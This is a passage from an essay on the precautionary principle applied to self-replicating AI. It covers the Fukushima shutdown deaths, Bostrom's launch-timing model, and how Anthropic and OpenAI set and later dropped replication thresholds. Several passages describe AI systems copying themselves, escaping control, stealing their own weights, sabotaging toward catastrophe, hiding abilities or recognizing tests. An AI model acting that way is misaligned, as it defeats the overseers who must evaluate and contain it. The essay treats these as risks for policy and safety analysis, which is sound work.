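Sunstein's and Wildavsky's arguments leave open how large the hidden harms of a precaution can be. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi tried to measure them in Japan. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and over the following months all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. The economists asked whether the higher prices had killed people.

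Japan's regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees, so their electricity prices rose by different amounts, in some places by as much as 38 percent. The economists used these differences to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and how that reduction changed the number of deaths at different temperatures. They found more deaths in very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less. Their 2019 paper covered Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold about 28 percent of its population, and estimated about 1,280 additional deaths there from 2011 to 2014.

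The accident itself has a smaller toll than many people assume. In a 2020 research brief, Neidell and colleagues reported that no deaths could yet be directly attributed to radiation, though projections suggested an eventual 130. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people. Including the projected radiation deaths, the total is 1,362, slightly more than the estimated deaths from higher prices in the 21 cities. If the rest of the country responded as those cities did, higher prices would have killed about 4,600 people nationwide. The economists concluded that within four years, higher prices had probably killed more people than the accident.

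That conclusion depends on the extrapolation. Rural homes, incomes and winters differ from those in large cities, and prices did not rise equally everywhere. The effect of price is also hard to isolate, because the government was asking people to save electricity in the same years. The version published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021 has a more cautious title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, and its abstract no longer compares the two death tolls.

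A more basic objection is that closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from higher prices should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused. The numbers still look bad for the shutdown. Even without any extrapolation, offsetting the 1,280 deaths in four years would have required the shutdown to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima about once every four years. The risk of a much worse accident, or one that ruined a large area of land, could justify the shutdown at a lower probability.

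The figures also leave out deaths from air pollution caused by burning extra fossil fuel, which would add to the shutdown's harm. But the government could have kept the reactors closed and subsidized heating for people at risk. Most of the accident's own toll came from the evacuation, itself a protective measure. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, but frail patients may have been in more danger from a hurried move than from the radiation.

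The study is good evidence that a precaution can kill many people without anyone noticing at the time. It can't be used to estimate how much harm restrictions on AI would do, because few of them would affect anything as essential as heating.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a version of Wildavsky's argument to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect it to change society a great deal but over decades. They recommend that governments focus on resilience, but they reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses for building models and bans on open-weight models.

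Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses to be where attacks arrive, such as email filters and secure operating systems, partly because a model often has no way to detect whether a task is harmful. A criminal who wants to steal passwords may ask a model for a persuasive email, and so may a marketing department. The harm comes from what the criminal does with the email, which the model has no access to. Defenses where attacks arrive work against human criminals and would also stop some replicators, since a replicator needs a way into each new machine regardless of who wrote it or which model it runs.

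People who think overreaction does more harm also doubt that nonproliferation can last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the same restriction. Defenders who obeyed the rules would lose tools that attackers could still get.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about concentration of power applies directly to replicators. If only a few companies may build powerful models, most applications will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will expose all of them. They give the example of the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same system. Taleb and colleagues worry about uniformity for the same reason, though they favor much stronger precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor add that outside researchers would lose the deep access that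 safety research requires. They are also more worried about people using AI to gain power over others than about AI escaping control, and nonproliferation concentrates that power.

They do not think estimates of catastrophic risk can settle the matter, and they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has comparable data about AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses vary by orders of magnitude. This objection applies less to replicators than to a takeover by superintelligence, because experiments can at least test whether an AI system can copy itself.

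Narayanan and Kapoor divide measures for resilience into four groups. Three, which include research funding, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that if they are wrong, the fourth group, which includes encouraging open-weight releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

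Critics have attacked the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technology may arrive gradually and yet be unlike anything before it. Its author still thinks the policy conclusions may be right, because slowing AI would weaken defenders while their adversaries sped up. In 2025, some readers moved toward the "normal" view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor discouraged this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that one product was too little evidence to justify the change.

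In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, but he thought the risks justified extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

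They point out that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and by their estimate open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also cite the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

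The 2026 essay also separates two arguments that readers had often treated as one. AI spreads slowly through the economy because organizations need time to change how they work, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore rest their case about misuse on whether defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do. Replicators install themselves on other people's machines without anyone choosing to adopt them, so the slow pace of adoption is no reassurance about them either.

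The case then depends on strong defenses, and its proponents concede that governments have so far done little to build them. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced to take extraordinary measures later. An advocate of precaution could use this concession to argue that restrictions are needed until governments have made that investment.

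### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people lose while they wait for AI to become safer. He calculates when to launch a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, if the aim is to give people now alive the longest expected lives. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

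In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would end aging and keep the death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

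The 1,400 years account for nearly all of this result. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Three quantities determine the best delay. The yearly death rate before launch is *m*₀, or 1/40, and after a successful launch it falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and declines at a continuous rate *r*. The best waiting time is then

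*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If safety work achieves nothing, the formula doesn't apply, and the choice is between launching now and never launching.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, and an immediate launch would have had an 80 percent chance of saving them, so waiting also costs about 2 percentage points. Gain and loss are nearly equal, and the best delay is only eight months. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these delays:

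| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

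Long delays are worthwhile when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A long delay is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and if it hardly improves, people die waiting for little benefit. But the result again depends heavily on the promise of a very long life. Replacing 1,400 years with 60 in the formula lengthens the eight-month delay to almost eleven years.

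The recommendation also depends on how people value the distant future. Bostrom ran the model with a discount of 3 percent a year, so that later years of life count for less. With a starting risk of 50 percent and no progress on safety, the recommendation changed from launching now to never launching. With progress of 1 percent a year, it changed from launching now to waiting 29 years. When he also assumed that life after a launch would be twice as good, the recommendation in both cases returned to launching now.

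The largest assumption concerns whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for other work. The earlier paper *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) instead considered what would be rational for humanity, and found an acceptable risk on the order of a few percent. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, objects that the calculation ignores future generations. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. In *Full speed ahead!*, he finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

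Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then be right to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40. Few people would accept that, so most must care about something besides the average.

Bostrom does not offer the calculation as a policy. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years at that point could be very valuable. He worries more about pauses that come too early or that governments manage badly. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt when it ended. A temporary ban might also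 become permanent.

The calculation is relevant to replicators only where a precaution would slow AI as a whole. Anyone proposing a broad halt to research out of fear of replicators would have to answer his argument in full, but someone proposing a ban on unapproved self-copying would not.

### Who gains from alarm

Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their own products. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is. Strict rules may benefit a large company that can afford lawyers and inspections, especially if the rules keep out smaller rivals or forbid open-weight models that compete with its own. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would entrench their companies. The same suspicion could apply to Zhou and Freeman's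 warning about household devices, because their employer, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and their scenario involves open-weight ones.

Opponents of regulation have interests as well. Meta was giving away the weights of its models when LeCun made that accusation, so it stood to lose from restrictions on them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were self-interested companies, though others were scholars and advocates of progress. *Laws of Fear*, a review in the Jesuit magazine *America*, criticized Sunstein's book for siding with industry in the debate over pollution and for including many papers written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group. Haggstrom suspects that a desire for glory makes the head of Anthropic too willing to press ahead.

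A warning from someone who profits from alarm can be true, but without other evidence it should change people's minds less than a warning from a disinterested expert. Suppose a hazard has a 10 percent chance of being real. A disinterested expert would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning raises the probability to 50 percent. A company that profits from alarm might warn 90 percent of the time if the hazard were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not, so its warning raises the probability to only about 14 percent.

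A company's financial interest is a reason to discount its word, but not an experiment that outsiders can repeat, because the result will be the same whoever profits from it. A warning that costs the company money, for example by delaying a product, also deserves more trust than one that only brings publicity. Suspicion is most useful when a company proposes a remedy, because the rule it wants may do more to hinder competitors than to stop replicators from spreading, even if its warning about them is accurate.

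## The case for measures that tighten as evidence grows

In the late 1990s the European Union's trading partners suspected it of using safety rules to keep out foreign products, including hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops. Partly in response, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out when officials may act on incomplete science and what limits apply when they do.

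EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle* lists conditions for precautionary measures. Measures should be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, treat similar cases alike and match measures already taken elsewhere. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They should also review each measure as new data arrive, and be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. The last two conditions make a precaution provisional. Officials can act before anyone has proved harm, but someone then has to find out whether the measure is needed.

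The Commission thought bans were sometimes the only possible response. It also kept the usual burden of proof. In most cases, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, European consumers and their associations have to show that a product is dangerous. But makers of products that the law treats as hazardous from the start, such as medicines and pesticides, must show that they are safe. A similar rule for AI might require a license for agents that can copy themselves but not for a chatbot without tools.

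If the probability of harm changes as researchers learn more, the best measure changes with it, so a rule that suits today's models will probably be too strict or too lax for next year's. Tightening measures as evidence grows is therefore more than a compromise between caution and boldness, because it can justify very light rules now and very heavy ones later.

### The consistency test

Almost everyone agrees that precautions should be proportionate, but they disagree about which ones are. The review *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a 2014 book in which the philosopher Daniel Steel tried to make the idea more exact. For Steel, a precautionary rule states how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. To be proportionate, the rule must be consistent, which means that it must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends.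 It must also be efficient, which means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

Sunstein objected that strong precaution forbids every option. Steel turns that objection into a test that some rules pass and others fail. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a strong rule that can be tested this way, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

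Suppose a government uses this rule to ban all self-replicating software. Read literally, the ban would cover some programs that keep large computer systems running by starting new copies of themselves when a machine fails. It would also stop researchers from releasing replicators on isolated networks to learn how to remove them. Criminals would ignore the ban, and defenders would face the next hostile replicator with less knowledge and weaker systems. The ban could therefore plausibly lead to the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so the rule also counts against the ban. The narrower ban on unapproved self-copying clearly satisfies the rule.

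The government could instead require manufacturers to secure their devices, for example by giving each one its own password and repairing flaws promptly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, goes further and recommends that governments require model developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such duties carry risks too, because automatic updates give one supplier access to millions of machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The owners recovered, so under a rule about catastrophes the disruption doesn't count against the duty. An attacker who took control of an update system could do worse, which is a reason to send updates out in stages.

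The outcome depends on how much harm the rule requires before it applies. If it applied to any serious disruption, the CrowdStrike failure would count against the duty to secure devices, and the rule would forbid the precaution it had recommended. The test is therefore good at exposing rules that are too broad. It doesn't settle how much evidence should be enough, and people who disagree about which mechanisms are plausible will still reach different conclusions when they use it.

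### Cautious courage

The philosopher Mark Bedau and Mark Triant discuss another kind of self-reproducing system in their essay "Social and Ethical Implications of Creating Artificial Cells". Scientists hope to assemble artificial cells, also called protocells, from nonliving components. A cell that reproduced and evolved outside the laboratory might spread and change in ways nobody intended, so the precautionary principle seems an obvious fit.

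Bedau and Triant reject the principle even here. They discuss what they call decisions in the dark, in which people cannot yet tell what their choices will lead to. Nobody can prove that something is safe before it has been built, so a principle that requires such proof would stop the work at the start. It would also give great weight to uncertain harms and very little to equally uncertain benefits, such as new medical treatments. Wildavsky's argument for learning by trial and error applies here too.

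They recommend replacing the principle with an attitude they call cautious courage, which lies between timidity and recklessness. It means looking for possible harms and benefits with equal care, accepting some risk when the benefits are worth it, and watching closely along the way. Someone with this attitude would favor building AI replicators in sealed test networks and would oppose both banning the research and releasing the replicators carelessly.

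However, cautious courage is an attitude, which makes it hard to enforce. Two equally courageous people could look at the same model and disagree about publishing its weights, and cautious courage sets no point at which either would have to stop. Bedau, Parke and colleagues (2009) came closer to a procedure in *Social and ethical checkpoints for bottom-up synthetic biology, or protocells*, which identified stages in protocell development at which scientists and regulators should pay particular attention to specific issues.

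### How a threshold commitment works

AI companies have turned checkpoints into threshold commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure once a model shows a stated ability. Anthropic (2023) published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Models of that time were at level 2, and the policy described what would move a model to level 3.

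Anthropic began by naming two abilities that mattered: making catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, and showing "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". It defined the second as a 50 percent overall success rate on a list of tasks covering basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world when no human tried to stop the model.

Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the processing power used in training with improvements in method. Testers had to try hard to draw out the ability, using techniques that cost up to 1 percent of the original training. A thief could train away a model's refusals for less than that, so a refusal did not count as inability, and the threshold depended on what the model could do rather than what it tended to do.

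Anthropic then set safeguards for level 3. Before training a level 3 model, it would secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It would deploy the model only if experts had tried and failed to make it assist in a catastrophe.

Finally, the company promised to pause if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready. The policy distinguished several cases:

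| What Anthropic finds | What it promised to do |
|---|---|
| The next level's safeguards are ready | Turn them on and continue training |
| Safeguards are missing, but the test was too cautious | Write better tests and update the policy before continuing |
| Safeguards are missing, and the model is close to the next level | Stay paused until the safeguards are in place |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them |
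| A model already on sale is more capable than the tests showed | Stop adding customers and look for serious risks in existing uses |

Anthropic set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a threshold six times lower in effective compute than the worrying level. A model that fell just short of the threshold on one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the worrying level by a factor of 1.5.

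Unlike deciding case by case, this arrangement requires the company to choose its response before it knows how much money a particular model would earn, and it lets outsiders check later whether the company kept its word. The largest costs also arise only if the ability appears, which partly answers the complaint that precautions waste money on dangers that never arrive.

OpenAI has applied such a threshold. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and that it required stronger safeguards. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A replicator that breaks into its hosts needs much the same skill, so a cybersecurity threshold partly covers replication.

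### What became of the replication threshold

Anthropic set its original replication threshold below the point where it expected real danger. In 2023 it thought that a level 3 model was unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. Its early guess was that level 4 would include a model "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" indefinitely, though determined people could still stop it.

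After about a year, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Replication appeared only in parentheses, as one example of an ability that might deserve similar attention. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require level 3 protection.

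According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that replication abilities at the level it first described didn't call for level 3 safeguards. It added a threshold for AI systems that can greatly speed up AI research, because such a speedup could bring on other dangers faster than anyone could assess them.

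The LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* promptly called the changed threshold "downgraded", because the company now promised to look more closely without committing itself to any particular action. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic also aimed to have level 3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. Another critique, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, observed that containment in the old policy was supposed to include preventing a model's own escape, whereas the new policy covered only security against theft. It conceded that the old policy had done little about escape at level 3.

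Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. It has thresholds for two degrees of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but no longer has one for replication. The closest to a replication threshold is the one for misaligned systems, meaning AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions. It applies when these systems have enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Such sabotage could include an escape, but the ability to replicate does not cross the threshold by itself. Anthropic still maintains its level 3 protections but now ties them to chemical and biological weapons.

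OpenAI's framework changed in a similar direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories of risk. A model reached the highest level if, for example, it could earn enough to sustain itself and copy itself in the wild with little human direction. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained at that level after safeguards.

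OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category, meaning an area that could pose risks of severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for research categories, but it sets no threshold at which it would have to act.

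The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the new models in the three tracked categories but gives no rating for replication. OpenAI's framework may soon change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, favored requiring structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues.

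Both companies dropped replication as a trigger while evidence of the ability was growing, which looks like the reverse of tightening with the evidence. In the companies' defense, replication alone does little harm, and they kept or added thresholds for abilities that could make a replicator dangerous, such as hacking. But those thresholds don't fully replace the old one. A model with modest hacking skills might still spread among badly secured devices, as Zhou and Freeman fear, without reaching "Critical" in cybersecurity.

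European rules also treat replication as a contributor to risk. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models that make copies of themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Its signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Self-replication is on the code's list of model capabilities that can lead to such risks. Developers define their own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable, and the code does not set a level of replication at which they must stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks.

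### When tests miss an ability

A threshold is only as useful as the test that shows whether a model has reached it. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which matters little. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It reasoned that the missing buffer was acceptable because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly as models grew, though it might need numerical predictions later. The same gaps in testing would matter much more for a model close to a dangerous level of ability.

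Testing has since become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that they may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

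Defenders of thresholds can answer by requiring more protection when a test is inconclusive. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if the company could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This approach causes more false alarms, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to find its own evidence convincing.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the more basic objection that a company which defends only against threats it can describe in detail is bound to fail, above all with autonomous replication. A replicator that can solve problems may find a route no one thought to test. Thresholds can't fully meet this objection. General measures, such as limiting what agents can reach and monitoring what they do, help against routes nobody foresaw, and a company can adopt them without waiting for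 a test.

### When companies move the line

A company that sets its own threshold can change it as its models get close to it. Tying measures to evidence does require some revision. The European Commission wanted officials to revise measures as science advanced, and a threshold that proves too strict should be loosened. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company loosened a threshold because the evidence supported it or because it was convenient. Anthropic published its reason for dropping the replication threshold, and its board has to approve changes to the policy. However, the changelog states the company's new belief about replication without the evidence for it, so an outsider cannot judge whether the change was justified.

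Competition gives companies a further reason to retreat. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic went further in 2026 by separating what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

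Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations. One is when it clearly leads in the most capable class of models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors in that class can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their protections. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing, a much weaker commitment than its 2023 promise.

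GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that voluntary thresholds are least reliable when they would be most burdensome to follow.

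The obvious remedy is to bind all the leading developers at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects stopping AI development but wants to slow it. He proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a governed pace for the whole field. OpenAI has proposed thresholds that all developers would share but left the exact levels open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both companies would gain if the law slowed their rivals too, so their support is weak evidence that the rules are well designed.

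### When evidence comes too late

Waiting for evidence is dangerous if the evidence will be an outbreak. Something that keeps doubling may look minor until shortly before it is widespread, and a regulator who tightens the rules after each count of infected machines may never catch up. A threshold commitment avoids this problem if it is triggered by what a model can do in a laboratory, because that evidence arrives before anything has spread.

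But the warning has to come early enough for people to build the safeguards, and faster progress leaves them less time. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a model would cross the original sixfold buffer in about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, it would take about five. A company that needed a year to build its safeguards, and started only when the test was triggered, would have to pause for about two months in the first case and seven in the second. A late start was safe because the company had promised to pause. Without that promise, it has to begin building safeguards well before any test is triggered.

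Open-weight models leave even less room for gradual tightening, because their developers cannot recall them. Other people may also connect such a model to better tools that give it abilities it lacked at release. Anthropic's first policy acknowledged that a level 3 model might never pass its deployment tests if the company released the weights. The decision to publish is the developer's last chance to respond to evidence, so the test has to account for abilities that others could add later.

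## Whether agency without consciousness warrants concern

A company can test whether a model can break into computers without knowing whether the model has experiences, so a threshold commitment doesn't require a position on machine consciousness. But many people treat consciousness as the deciding issue. Some reason that a machine without feelings has no wants and therefore can't threaten anyone. Others see a machine pursue a goal and conclude that it must have an inner life.

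Both groups confuse whether an unconscious agent can be dangerous with whether anyone can wrong it, meaning mistreat it in a way that matters for its own sake. People can badly wrong a newborn baby, which is no danger to anyone, but they can't wrong a landslide, however dangerous it is.

### Butler's war on machines

People worried about machines that reproduce long before there were computers. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep there, applied Darwin's new theory to machinery. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and that this does for machines what natural selection does for animals, only much faster. Butler expected machines to succeed humans as the dominant beings on Earth. He thought their power to regulate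 themselves and act by themselves would serve in place of a human intellect.

Butler thought people would live fairly well under the machines, as horses and dogs live under people, because the machines would need someone to feed and repair them. The letter still ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler wrote that if readers called this impossible, they would only prove that they were already enslaved. Much of the letter is a joke, but its ending makes the serious point that dependence alone can make people unable to give up a machine, even if they can still turn it off.

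Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a country that has banned most machinery. One chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, gives extracts from the fictional treatise that persuaded the country to ban it. The treatise describes a plant that closes its petals on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots toward the window. It argues that if such purposeful behavior involves some consciousness, advanced machines may have the beginnings of it too. If the behavior involves none, then conscious humans descended from unconscious things, and conscious machines could likewise descend from unconscious ones. The treatise admits that the most advanced existing machines are harmless, but calls for destroying them because machines are improving so quickly.

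Butler's *Erewhon* answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that machines already make other machines. People help them do it, but red clover also needs a bumblebee to reproduce. The comparison fits software replicators well, since a computer worm needs a machine that somebody else built and keeps running.

In the novel, the Erewhonians forbid new inventions and destroy every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reach by bargaining. The dispute over machines also causes a civil war that reportedly halves the population, and the opponents of machinery invent new weapons to win it.

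Butler also had a rival Erewhonian writer argue that machines are extra limbs. On this view, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a person's memory "goes in his pocket-book", and a machine has no more purposes of its own than an arm does. A people that destroyed its machines would therefore be mutilating itself. The argument suits umbrellas, but it works less well for a machine that keeps going without its owner, as a computer worm does when its author loses interest or dies.

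### Machines with the wrong purpose

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, identified a danger that does not depend on whether machines have purposes of their own. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered a machine that acts so fast or so irrevocably that people cannot intervene before it has finished. He warned that people using such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

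Wiener illustrated this with a horror story, "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive that sum as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. The paw grants what they asked for, without malice, but they had not asked that their son should live. Wiener feared that a machine trained to win war games might similarly recommend a plan that counted as a victory under the game's scoring but destroyed the country the machine was meant to defend.

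Wiener had based his argument partly on a program that learned to play checkers well enough to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or follow from the programmer's.

Samuel may well have been right about this, but Wiener did not need to deny it. Suppose a researcher writes a program to measure how far software can spread, tells it to reach as many computers as possible and forgets to set a limit. The program has only the researcher's purpose and carries it out faithfully, but if it spreads too fast for the researcher to recall, the result is still a disaster. Samuel's wording also allows a machine to have intentions that its programmer never thought of, as long as they follow from the programmer's own.

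### Competence without understanding

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to define agency without referring to minds. They count a system as an agent if it and its surroundings affect each other (interactivity), it can change its own state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). In their view, an agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent, whether or not it feels or understands anything.

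Whether something has these properties depends on what the observer looks at. Floridi and Sanders discuss a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play tic-tac-toe. An observer sees it follow fixed rules in a single game and sees it improve only over a series of games.

Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability, which means being the source of a harm, from responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame for it. An artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, and people may respond by modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting it without a backup. Critics such as the philosopher Deborah Johnson reply that computers cannot be moral agents because they have no intentions of their own, and that responsibility lies with the designers and users. But modifying, isolating or deleting a harmful agent makes sense even if Johnson is right,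 since a hospital that finds an intruding program in its network has to disconnect it before anyone knows whom to blame.

However, the definition is a poor measure of danger. A worm can respond to the computers it meets and keep running without instructions, but if its rules never change, it is not an agent by these criteria. It may still do far more harm than a program that learns to play tic-tac-toe.

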